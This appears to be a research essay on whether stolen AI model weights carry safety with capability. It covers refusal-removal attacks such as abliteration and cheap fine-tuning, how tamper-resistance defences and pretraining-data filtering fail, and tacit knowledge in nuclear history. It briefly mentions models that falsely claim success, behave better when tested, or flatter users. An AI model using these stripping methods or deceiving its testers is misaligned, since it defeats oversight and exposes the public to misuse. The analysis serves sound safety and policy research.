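Refusal also depends on a small part of what the model computes. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), refusals in many chat models depend on a single direction in their internal activity. Suppressing that direction, a technique called "abliteration", stops most refusals and leaves most other behaviour intact. Refusal is less simple in newer models, and *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites studies in which it involves several directions or differs by category of harm.

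Refusals can hide much of what a model can do, as OpenAI showed when it tried to turn its open-weight model gpt-oss to harmful ends before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that the finished model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. A version that OpenAI trained to comply and gave more training in biology beat the human experts' score. OpenAI attributes part of the gain to the extra biology training and part to removing the refusals.

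### What removal costs

The best-known figures for the cost of undoing a model's safety training are from 2023 and now out of date. That year, researchers compromised the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, reports in CTC Sentinel (2026) that others cut the refusal rate of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B to about 1% for under $200. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several such results and calls trained safety behaviour shallow and cheap to reverse.

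The researchers got the GPT-3.5 result without the model's weights, by using a service through which OpenAI lets customers train its models further. *The Open-Weight Paradox* therefore argues that restricting weights misses the more basic weakness. But a company that runs such a service can inspect the training data and close the account, which nobody can do to a thief with stolen weights.

Money is now a minor obstacle for small and medium-sized models. Since 2024 people have had techniques that need no further training of the usual kind and run on a single graphics chip, and they have put many stripped models online. Casper and colleagues reckon that even an attack lasting thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.)

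There is less evidence on the largest models. Hadley says that people have stripped the safeguards from large open-weight systems within days of release, and that researchers have shown targeted removal on Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. But he adds that the process is uncertain at that scale and often makes the model worse. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compares recent Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral models with their predecessors and concludes that the newer ones do not uniformly resist removal.

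In a test on gpt-oss-120b, its larger open model, OpenAI reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while keeping the model's scores on general benchmarks such as graduate-level science questions. The company assumed an attacker with strong engineers and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but did not estimate the cost of removing refusals separately. Even that budget is a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading model.

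*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic measurements. It tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, with up to 40 settings for each. The altered models were scored from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests, counting only attacks that lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Every model reached at least 0.74 under some attack. In a smaller trial, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version 0.83, so size gave no protection in that range.

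The limit on lost capability matters because careless tampering can ruin a model. Without the limit, the harshest attack on Qwen3-8B cut its general score from 59% to 18%. A model damaged this much complies with any request but is much less useful to a criminal. A thief therefore needs some skill or patience, though 40 attempts on a small model are not many.

Publicly downloadable models that have been stripped of safeguards behave as these results suggest. Tech Against Terrorism put harmful requests to 27 models, including two that third parties had deliberately stripped. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The baseline was not very high, since only 57% of responses across the pilot were full refusals. Hadley, whose organisation built the benchmark, is campaigning for more testing of this kind.

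### Training a model to resist

Some researchers try to make trained safety behaviour survive an attack. In a method called TAR, developers simulate an attacker's further training many times during safety training and adjust the weights so that the model stays cautious. In circuit breaking, developers train the model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material.

According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but outside testers have broken the best of them in several hundred training steps. *TamperBench* tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without two published defences, including CRL, which builds on circuit breaking.

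| Version | General score before tampering | Worst harmfulness after tampering (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | About 45% | 0.88 |
| CRL | About 45% | 0.87 |
| TAR | About 18% | 0.76 |

TAR reduced the harm a little and the model's general ability a great deal. About 8 of the 27 points the model lost came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's usefulness.

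The defences did better against a weaker attack. When the attack ran for only 64 steps and just 2% of its training data was harmful, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but it failed against the full attack. Such defences might help when customers damage a model by accident, but anyone able to steal frontier weights is unlikely to stop after 64 steps.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

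A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the pre-training data, so that a thief who strips the model's refusals gains little dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on the full data and the others on data filtered to remove documents on biology that could bear on weapons. They used relatively harmless scientific topics as a stand-in for the dangerous ones. The simplest filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. A more precise version had a small classifier review the flagged documents, and the whole procedure used less than 1% of the computing power that training required.

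The filtered models did about as well as the full one on general knowledge, and no better than chance on the harder of two tests of the removed biology. The team then attacked them with further training on the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted substantially for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as defences that developers add after pre-training. Ordinary further training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those added defences, but did not restore the missing biology in the filtered models.

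O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount". The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, so someone who can run a hundred steps can run many thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training material. Their own research dataset and tests, which cover only the harmless stand-in topics, cost more than $200,000. That expense might stop a criminal gang, but a state that can break into a frontier developer could easily afford it and has its own biologists.

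The method also has limits that more filtering would not remove. The filtered models answered questions well when given a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who has the passage could read it without the model, although a model that explains it may still help a novice. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from answering this way, but an attacker who combined further training with supplied documents defeated all the defences.

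Filtering training data seems to keep harmful knowledge out of a model but not to make the model less willing to comply with harmful requests. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from the training data, their models were sometimes easier to talk into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents that a developer can remove, while a tendency such as complying with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge. Casper and colleagues regard filtering for hacking as an open question because the skills of attack and defence overlap so much.

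OpenAI's gpt-oss result is weak evidence against filtering because OpenAI only roughly halved several biology datasets, whereas O'Brien's team removed everything their filter caught. The model's biology scores were no lower than those of o4-mini, which had no such reduction, but the remaining data still gave it plenty to learn from.

It is unknown whether a stolen frontier model would lack any dangerous knowledge. UK AISI says that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported looking into filtering training data, but that their methods and results are not public. *Deep Ignorance* tested models much weaker than frontier models, mostly with multiple-choice questions.

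### Refusing and being honest

A model's refusals guard against misuse. Protection against misalignment depends on other behaviors, such as reporting failures truthfully, staying within a task and not deceiving the person in charge. Most thieves would want to keep those behaviors.

There is some evidence that a model's sensitivity to harm is separate from its tendency to refuse. According to *Fool's Gold*, models encode whether something is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, so a model stripped of its refusals may still register the harm in a request it carries out. In Tang and Yen's distillation experiments, student models likewise picked up a teacher's tendency to avoid harm without reliably refusing more.

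Other evidence suggests that tampering with a model can change more than intended. Hadley says that stripped models can behave quite differently from the originals, and cites a July 2026 study of how removing refusals affects models' decisions. Tang and Yen found that fine-tuning a student model on safety data, which was meant to make it more careful, nearly eliminated its tendency to avoid harm.

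None of this measures honesty directly. The safety tests in *TamperBench* all concern harmful requests, and OpenAI measured its altered models' refusals and their skill in biology and hacking. Neither team checked whether a model that had lost its refusals also became more likely to lie to its user or hide a mistake. If O'Brien and colleagues are right that filtering works for facts and not for tendencies, it would do little to protect honesty. Refusals would probably disappear quickly after a hostile theft, but it is unclear whether honesty would too.

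### Four different thefts

The safety a thief ends up with depends on which file they take and what they do with it.

A thief might take a version from before safety training. The base model at the end of pre-training has no trained refusals, but it is also less useful, and the thief would have to do the later stages of training. In *TamperBench*, before any tampering, the base version of Mistral-7B scored 0.31 for harmfulness and the chat version 0.64, probably because the base model followed instructions poorly. A "helpful-only" version, which a developer trains to comply with every request so that it can measure the model's abilities, would be a more serious loss. OpenAI used such a version of its o3 model as a comparison for gpt-oss. Anyone who stole one would have the finished capability without the safety, and no refusals to remove. The only protection in either file would come from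 any filtering the developer had done of the pre-training data.

A thief who only runs the finished model keeps the most safety. The model's refusals still work and will stop some casual misuse. But the thief can rephrase a request as often as they like, with no filter and no risk of an account ban. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, changing the stated reason for a request from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, with only one attempt per request. Another 15% of all responses warned about the danger and then gave the content anyway. Much of what a government would want from a stolen model, such as translation or ordinary software, would not trigger a refusal.

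Running the model also takes equipment. Hadley notes that a model of 2.8 trillion parameters is too large for any home computer, but he calls this a logistical barrier that disappears once someone with enough machines offers a version with its safeguards removed as an online service. A criminal gang that stole a model of that size would need such a host, while a state or a large company would not.

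A company that adapted a stolen model to its own products would probably weaken the model's refusals unintentionally, as harmless training did in *TamperBench*. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a repair that copies the original model's refusal direction into the adapted one. A thief would already have the original model needed for this repair, so failing to restore the refusals would be neglect.

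A hostile thief might also hope to make the model more dangerous than the original. OpenAI's attempt to do this with gpt-oss suggests there is a limit to how dangerous a model can be made. Even with OpenAI's best methods, the altered model scored below o3 on nearly all of the biology tests that OpenAI ran itself, and it did worse than human experts at correcting laboratory procedures. OpenAI had an interest in these results because it used them to justify releasing the model, but an outside organisation, SecureBio, took part in some of the testing and found the altered model about level with o3. The limit would be higher for a stolen frontier model because the thief would start from a stronger model.

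The last case is a model with a flaw its developer has not noticed, such as claiming success on tasks it has failed or behaving better when it detects a test. The thief would get the flaw along with the skills, and stripping the refusals would not be aimed at fixing it. The copy would also lack the monitoring that Google DeepMind proposes as a second line of defence. If the developer later fixed the flaw, the copy would still have it, just as a copy of GPT-4o taken in April 2025 would have kept flattering its users. This case is based on reasoning rather than experiments, since neither *TamperBench* nor OpenAI's study included a deliberately deceptive model. Even a thief with no malicious intent, such as a government agency that wanted the model for routine work, could put it in charge of important systems without the tests that would reveal the flaw, because the developer's staff hold those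 tests and the stolen file does not include them.

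## Whether safety is harder to copy than capability

A thief could steal a developer's safety tests along with the weights, since both are files. Knowing how to act on the test results is harder to steal, because staff learn it on the job and rarely write it down in full. They learn, for example, which odd answers deserve a week of investigation and who can delay a launch until someone has explained them. If most of a company's safety depends on this kind of knowledge while most of its capability is stored in files, theft would spread capability without safety even if the thief had no objection to safety.

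### Knowledge that documents leave out

The chemist Michael Polanyi developed the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, Dennis explains that Polanyi had a political motive. He feared that governments would try to plan science, and argued that a scientist's skill is too personal for a state to take over.

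The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi give the usual definitions in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996). Explicit, or codified, knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy in documents or files. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has fully put into words, and perhaps nobody can. For example, most people can ride a bicycle but could not write instructions that would teach a child to ride one.

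The sociologist Harry Collins showed that advanced physics also depends on such knowledge. For *The TEA Set* (1974), he visited laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser that runs at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it in 1970, and by the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. The Canadians had published papers and received visitors, but Collins met nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Laboratories succeeded after visits and telephone calls, or after someone who knew the laser came to work with them. The skill passed between laboratories through twelve links, four of which involved people moving long-term.

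One missing detail was where to put the capacitor, a heavy electrical component. Collins explains in Physics Today's *Q&A* that people who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the top electrode. Those who had only a circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, which made the connecting lead too long for the laser to work.

The experts could not always supply such details, because they didn't know which ones mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British group found this machining impossible, while an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

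Seven laboratories and one device are a narrow basis for a general rule. Collins accepted that someone might reinvent the laser without any contact, and a British and a French laboratory were only about six months behind the Canadians on a later version. The written instructions also improved. One later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, though the American university team that tried to follow it first telephoned its writers to check the measurements.

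### Copying an atomic bomb

The best-known application of this idea to a dangerous technology is MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argue that if the world stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, the skill would be lost as the people who had it died, and a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb even with the documents. They drew on the history of the wartime American project, interviews with nearly fifty current or retired staff of weapons laboratories, and the history of how the bomb spread.

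| Country | What it had from an earlier project | Work began | First test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing | 1942 | 1945 |
| Soviet Union | A spy's detailed diagram and description | 1945 | 1949 |
| Britain | Staff who had worked on the American bomb | 1947 | 1952 |
| France | No design that is known | 1955 | 1960 |
| China | Soviet training, and some notes on implosion | About 1955 | 1964 |

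The Soviet case comes closest to a pure theft of documents. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, gave Soviet intelligence the design, and a Soviet team set out to copy it. Yuli Khariton, who led the team, asked for 70 people for the first design centre. Officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said the stolen information had not substantially reduced the experimental work. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at the American laboratory, and they wrote a manual from memory, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it.

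Pakistan reportedly received a tested Chinese nuclear weapon design and still took several years to master it. One American official said that having detailed instructions doesn't mean you can build a working weapon on the first try.

MacKenzie and Spinardi set out most of the objections themselves. The dates in the table include the time each country took to produce uranium or plutonium, so they do not measure how long the design work took. Speed also depends on money and urgency. Most of the designers they interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to call experience irreplaceable. The designers had also worked on advanced weapons, which leave less room for error than simple ones.

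The test record is a more serious problem for the claim that the skill is so hard to transfer. If it were, the newcomers' first bombs should often have failed, yet the first tests outside the United States all seem to have worked. The conspicuous failures came from Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, whose first two tests in 1953 were fizzles despite its full access to the first laboratory's documents. But Livermore had deliberately tried a different design, so its failures are weak evidence about copying. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs also made that step faster than the Americans had.

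Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme and makes it more expensive but probably does not stop it. He adds that a technology depends less on tacit knowledge over time. When biologists first used PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but now laboratories buy a machine to do it.

### The asymmetry claim

The claim for AI is that a frontier company's capability is mostly recorded in code, weights and training recipes, while its safety depends mostly on people's habits, judgement and authority. Copying the company's files would then transfer a larger share of its capability than of its safety.

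Safety can be harder to copy than capability only when it consists of practices. Trained refusals are in the weights, and filters are software, so a thief can copy both. Some safety practices depend on authority, which is not really knowledge. A copier might know exactly which of the originator's staff may block a launch and still give nobody in its own company that power, so some apparent failures to copy safety would be decisions not to adopt it.

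### What a stolen insight delivers

The claim assumes that capability is easy to copy from files, which is true of some files. Weights are the extreme case, because they contain the results of the training team's skill. A thief can run stolen weights without the team or its skill, much as a biologist can use a purchased PCR machine without knowing how to build one.

A training recipe is more like Fuchs's diagram, because the copier learns from it which of many possible methods works. Suppose a laboratory has ten promising ideas, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. Testing them one at a time, it would find the good one after five and a half months on average. A stolen message naming that idea cuts this to one month. A laboratory with enough chips to test all ten at once would save no time, but it would save the computing needed to test the other nine. That saving matters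 more to companies with few chips, including several Chinese developers. Likewise, the Soviet team's knowledge of the American project gave it the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

The copier still has to make the recipe work. Meta's account of training OPT-175B, a large language model it released in 2022, shows some of what that involves. Hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. Sometimes the model's error shot up, and the engineers went back to an earlier saved version and lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They had to judge how far back to go and how much to lower the rate.

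Stolen code conveys more than a diagram or an article, because it includes thousands of settings that they would leave out. But it is written for the originator's chips, network and data, so a copier with different equipment has to work out which settings to change. An experienced team can fill such gaps from its own practice. Alibaba or DeepSeek could probably do a great deal with a few sentences from an OpenAI engineer, while Ding's start-up, which planned to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, would have had far more to work out. Distillation helps the weakest copiers most, but algorithmic secrets probably help the strongest, which were already the closest to finding the ideas themselves.

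### How much safety is written down

The other half of the claim, that safety is mostly tacit, also needs qualifying, because companies write down much of their safety work. They publish safety frameworks, research papers on their methods, and system cards, which report a new model's test results. A thief inside a company's private code repository might find the tests themselves.

Some published safety documents leave out practical know-how, as the early laser papers did. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. A system card may report that testers found little sign of deception without describing the odd transcripts they argued over before reaching that conclusion. Amazon's framework requires "appropriate" mitigations, but someone still has to decide which mitigations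 are appropriate.

MacKenzie and Spinardi found that when a laboratory makes two nuclear weapons to the same design, a designer has to judge whether they are the same for practical purposes. AI companies face a similar question all the time. When a company tests a model and then trains it a little more before release, someone must decide whether the old results still hold. A written policy can require new tests after a "significant" change, but it can't settle every case.

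Safety tests may be hard to copy because testing is itself a skill. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) examines Russian measurements of how well sapphire crystals keep vibrating, which Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat. Collins attributed part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. Probing a model for deception is at least as delicate as measuring a crystal. But Collins also suggested that slightly more detailed experimental reports would help other scientists repeat the results, so better write-ups might make safety tests easier to copy too.

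Written rules are least useful for learning who holds authority. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The dispute was not publicly about the safety of any particular model, but anyone who had stolen OpenAI's governance documents that autumn would have been misled about who could overrule whom.

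Capability and safety both depend partly on written material and partly on tacit knowledge. Nobody has measured the proportions in any AI company, and they probably vary between companies. Safety is clearly harder to copy than capability for stolen weights. This is plausible for stolen code but doubtful for a stolen training idea, which may be as hard to use without experienced people as a safety test protocol.

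### What the copier can see

A better argument for the asymmetry, which doesn't depend on the proportions, starts from how people acquire tacit skill. They try, fail and try again, so they have to notice when they fail. Collins chose to study the laser partly because anyone could see whether a copy worked. A laboratory whose laser failed knew it had missed something and arranged another visit. The failure of Livermore's first bomb was also easy to see, because the explosion left the test tower standing.

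AI companies get similar signals about capability. A copier that has missed a training trick can see that its model scores below the originator's on a published benchmark, and it can keep adjusting until the gap closes. If it has missed a safety practice, such as having two people read the strangest test transcripts before each release, its benchmark scores don't fall. The omission may even look like an improvement, because the company finishes sooner.

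MacKenzie and Spinardi describe this kind of defect in Iraq's plans for an atomic bomb, which inspectors examined after the 1991 Gulf War. The Iraqis doubted that the explosives a missile could carry would squeeze the core hard enough, so they planned a core much closer to the point of setting off a chain reaction than Western experts thought wise. A fire or a small knock might have detonated it. One inspector said he wouldn't want to be nearby "if it fell off the edge of this desk". A test explosion could have shown the Iraqis that their bomb worked, but not that it was unsafe to store.

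Some copiers notice such dangers without waiting for an accident. The British team began by copying an American design that crews had assembled on the ground. They thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon and planned to finish the assembly in flight, then worried that the weapon might accidentally become critical during that step. In 1950 their leader, William Penney, reluctantly changed the central part of the design, which required a new round of laborious calculations. The British took more care over this danger than the Americans had, because their engineers went looking for it.

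A hypothetical calculation shows how much it matters to look for missing know-how. Suppose a copier lacks ten pieces of know-how about capability and ten about safety, all equally hard to put into words, and fixes each gap as soon as it notices it. If the chance of noticing any given gap in a month is p, the average number of gaps of that kind left after t months is 10 × (1 − p)^t.

| How the copier finds the gap | Chance per month | Gaps left after a year |
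|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores (capability) | 90% | Practically none |
| Accidents and complaints only (safety) | 2% | About 8 |
| Regular, thorough testing (safety) | 30% | Fewer than 1 |

The first two rows differ greatly even though the know-how is equally tacit in both. The third row is the main objection to the argument, because a copier that tests thoroughly can produce its own feedback. If so, a good set of safety tests is the most useful thing a copier could take from the originator, more useful than refusals. But tests detect only the problems their designers thought to look for, and a model that behaves better when it detects a test would score well even if the gap remained.

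Feedback about safety can also fail to reach the developer. When a model programs badly, its customers complain to the company that made it or switch to a competitor. When a criminal uses a downloaded model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital is harmed, and the developer may never learn which model the criminal used. A developer that copied its model may therefore learn nothing even from a real safety failure.

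The originator has the same trouble seeing its own safety gaps. OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering and withdrew it only after users complained publicly. If originators learn slowly too, their lead in tacit safety knowledge may be small, and a copier without that knowledge loses less than the slogan implies. Theft can still make a difference, because a company that improves gradually has some of its accidents while its models are weak. A copier that jumps ahead with stolen weights or insights skips those accidents and may have its first serious one with a much stronger model. No study has tested this directly.

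If the argument is right, copiers should soon correct the faults that users quickly notice, such as rudeness, flattery or refusing harmless requests. They should be slowest to correct rare or hidden faults, such as deception or a willingness to help with biological weapons, which only a few users would ever ask for.

### What people carry with them

Hiring can move both kinds of tacit knowledge. In the 1930s, the physicist Merle Tuve brought in a graduate of the Berkeley laboratory that had invented the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, to make sure his own would work. Dennis also cites reports that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers about detonators.

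One recruit brings only part of what the old team knew. The British scientists had worked in many parts of the American bomb project, but together they still lacked knowledge of whole areas of it. In a later book Collins went further and argued that some tacit knowledge belongs to a community and not to any of its members. According to Taber's (2013) review, individuals draw on this shared knowledge like parasites. If that is right, an engineer who leaves an AI company loses some of their skill, because part of it depended on colleagues who knew what to check.

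AI researchers often change employers, and Anthropic is the clearest case of a move that bears on safety. A group of OpenAI researchers, including Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, left and founded Anthropic in 2021. They brought experience in training large models and a shared concern about the dangers. As founders, they could also decide when the company would release a model. All three are unusual in ordinary hiring.

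Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future, much more capable AI. He resigned in May 2024, complaining publicly that safety had lost out to products, and OpenAI broke up the team. Within weeks he joined Anthropic, where he led similar research. His expertise moved with him, but he could work on safety at Anthropic only because its leaders wanted him to and gave him a team. His resignation also suggests that a company can lose safety know-how without any theft, leaving less for a later copier to take.

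The best-known recruits from American companies to Chinese ones have been model builders. Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind for ByteDance in 2025 to lead research on its models, and Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, went to Tencent. These are only two cases, and both were ordinary job changes. Anthropic and the US agencies have not accused either company of distillation. Model builders may also bring safety habits with them, since they have worked under release rules and sat in meetings where people argued over test results. But a company that hires someone to raise its benchmark scores has no particular reason to ask about that experience, and the recruit has no authority to introduce a former employer's rules.

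A safety specialist who joins an organization that copies AI capabilities brings the skill of testing, and perhaps a sense of which results are alarming. But even if the specialist wants to bring the safety rules along, the new employer decides whether a launch waits for test results.

### What a copier would have to reproduce

The nuclear industry has thought hard about the part of safety that rules don't capture. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency began to use the term "safety culture". In 1991 they defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give safety issues the attention their significance deserves, as an overriding priority.

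The advisers' definition covers a framework, made up of an organisation's policies and what its managers do, and the way staff at every level respond to it. A copier could take the policies from documents, but not the way staff respond. The advisers also asked for a questioning attitude, a careful approach to the work and good communication, which are ways people behave when nobody has told them what to do.

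An AI company's safety framework would include a rule that certain test results stop a release. A copier could adopt that rule quickly, but it would also need a tester who reports an odd result three days before a launch, a manager who doesn't punish the tester for it, and a chief executive who accepts the delay while competitors go ahead. People learn whether to behave this way by seeing what happened to the last person who did. A copier that stole the minutes of a meeting about delaying a release might learn what was decided, but its own staff would still need to see how their managers act.

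Safety culture is also easy to fake, and outsiders have trouble checking it even at the company that developed the capability. A company's statement that safety is its priority is weak evidence. Better evidence would be that it postponed a launch because of a test, or changed a model at some sacrifice before anyone outside had complained.

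## Earlier technologies copied without their safety engineering

Nobody has traced a serious accident to a copied AI model, so evidence about how copying affects safety over decades has to come from older industries. The Soviet atomic programme is the clearest case of a rival taking a dangerous technology without permission. The technology for the Bhopal chemical plant, China's high-speed trains and France's nuclear reactors came from willing sellers or owners. These cases are useful for comparison because theft cannot explain any failure to transfer safety engineering along with the technology.

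### What the Soviet atomic project took

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States had used two on Japan. American strategists had assumed that a Soviet bomb was about a decade away. The design roughly copied Fat Man, the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall had both passed it to Soviet intelligence. Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at the American weapons laboratory, gave a detailed description of Fat Man and of several ways to purify plutonium.

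The Soviet team also had an official American account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth, which the US government released on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It described which methods of making bomb material had worked and roughly how. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, allowed the outline to be published because he thought people would soon work it out from the newspapers, but he withheld the details. Critics at the time replied that the outline was the valuable part, since anyone who followed it would discover the details along the way.

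A Russian translation soon appeared. The first American printing mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect, in which some fission products absorb neutrons the chain reaction needs, had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington state. Censors cut that sentence from the edition sold from September 1945. The Russian translators mostly followed the later edition, but their version contains the missing sentence word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who reviewed the translation in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet expert had studied the original in great detail.

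That sentence warned the Soviet team about a failure, so they did get a little of the originator's safety knowledge. The remedy was harder to learn from a book. Hanford's reactors survived the poisoning because DuPont, which built them, had insisted on about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for. Smyth also wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* that the designers had to investigate every possible cause of failure, however unlikely, and would never use a large share of the results, none of which reach someone who copies only what worked.

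Historians disagree about how much the spying mattered. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, calls the intelligence "very valuable" but gives more weight to prewar Soviet physics. Leningrad had Europe's first cyclotron, and Khariton, the bomb team's leader, had spent two years in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge. The Moscow Times' *Ex-KGB* reports a similar argument from the intelligence side, that Soviet scientists could not have understood the stolen material unless they were already close to the answer. In September 1951 the Soviets tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design, which suggests that the stolen design saved them about two years. This estimate is rough, because the later bomb also drew on intelligence and neither bomb could be built until the country had made enough plutonium.

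### The plutonium works at Mayak

The Soviets made the plutonium at Mayak, a secret complex in the southern Urals that they probably modelled on Hanford. Hanford's reactors held their fuel in horizontal channels, but the Soviet designers chose vertical ones to deal with uneven heating, according to *Industrial uranium-graphite reactors for plutonium production*.

Mira Kosenko, a doctor who treated people irradiated by the plant, describes the start-up of its first reactor in *Where Radiobiology Began in Russia* (2010). The reactor started on 19 June 1948, and the operators had to shut it down a day later because uranium slugs had fused to the surrounding graphite. Workers drilled the slugs out by hand. When the same thing happened a month later, the project's leaders refused to authorise a shutdown and told the plant's staff to manage with the equipment they had.

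By January 1949 the aluminium pipes in the reactor had corroded and the graphite was soaked. The reactor contained all the uranium the project had accumulated, so the leaders decided to save the fuel and accept the radiation doses. Workers, including thousands of prisoners, removed 39,000 slugs and sorted them by hand for reuse. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, sat in the reactor hall inspecting slugs through a magnifying glass. The chief engineer, Efim Slavsky, later wrote that Kurchatov could have died if he had stayed until the sorting was finished.

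Some of this probably does come from copying without help. Slavsky recalled that at first "we could not understand what the problem was" with the pipes, and an engineer from Hanford might have spotted the trouble sooner. But the doses that workers received are harder to blame on missing knowledge, because the Soviets knew a good deal about the danger:

- Before Mayak opened, Kurchatov reported that mice, rats and dogs exposed to a small experimental reactor had all died, some of them instantly.
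- Mayak's routine limit was 15 roentgens a year. The American wartime limit was 0.1 roentgen a day, which adds up to about 30 over 300 working days, so the Soviet rule was stricter on paper.
- In 1946 the government ordered a secret radiation-biology laboratory about 40 kilometres from the reactor. Its scientists included interned Germans and Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky, a world expert on the effects of radiation, whom the Soviets had brought back from Berlin as a prisoner.

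The Soviet project acquired safety expertise along with the bomb but didn't use it when people needed protection. A former worker remembered soldiers mopping up radioactive spills and receiving 5 roentgens a visit. They received up to 45 in three months, three times the annual limit, before fresh soldiers replaced them.

Secrecy kept workers and medical staff at the plant from information they needed about radiation. One group of workers dug a trench in contaminated ground outside the plant and sat on its edge. When they became nauseous, medical staff treated them for food poisoning and sent them back to the same place. Doctors recognised radiation sickness only after the men's skin and blood had changed. The plant's medical department had no access to workers' doses until 1954. Brown, an American historian of the plutonium industry, writes that security officials made workers memorise complicated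 blueprints and procedures while keeping them ignorant of what the materials could do to them.

Brown also says the managers cut corners on training and safety to save money, working "on a shoe-string budget", while Shamberg says the project got all the resources it needed. Both may be right if the money went to whatever produced plutonium soonest. In the foreword to Kosenko's report, the American doctor Glen Reeves blames pressure from above to catch up with the United States. As a result, the plant cooled used fuel for less time before dissolving it, so the chemical workers handled material that was more radioactive.

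### The river and the tank

Mayak also put liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers downstream used for drinking, cooking and watering their gardens. In Kosenko's report, the plant released only weak waste, below a thousandth of a curie per litre, and kept the stronger waste in ponds and tanks. (A curie is an old unit of radioactivity.)

According to *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production*, the river had received an estimated 300,000 curies each of strontium-90 and caesium-137 by the end of 1951. Making a gram of plutonium creates about 3.3 curies of strontium-90, so 300,000 curies correspond to a little over 90 kilograms of plutonium, close to everything the plant is thought to have produced by then. If the estimates are right, the plant was keeping almost none of its strontium out of the river in those years, regardless of the rule about weak waste.

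Doctors found serious illness in the villages, the plant stopped the direct dumping, and the authorities moved several thousand people out of about 20 villages.

Tanks were the safer alternative, but the cooling of one failed, and the waste heated up until it exploded on 29 September 1957. The explosion released 20 million curies of radioactive material, most of which fell near the tank. The wind carried the rest over farmland to the north-east, and the authorities evacuated more than 10,000 people, some only after many months. The West calls the accident Kyshtym, after the nearest town on the map, because Mayak's own town was secret. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described the accident in a British magazine in 1976, and the Soviet government admitted it in 1989.

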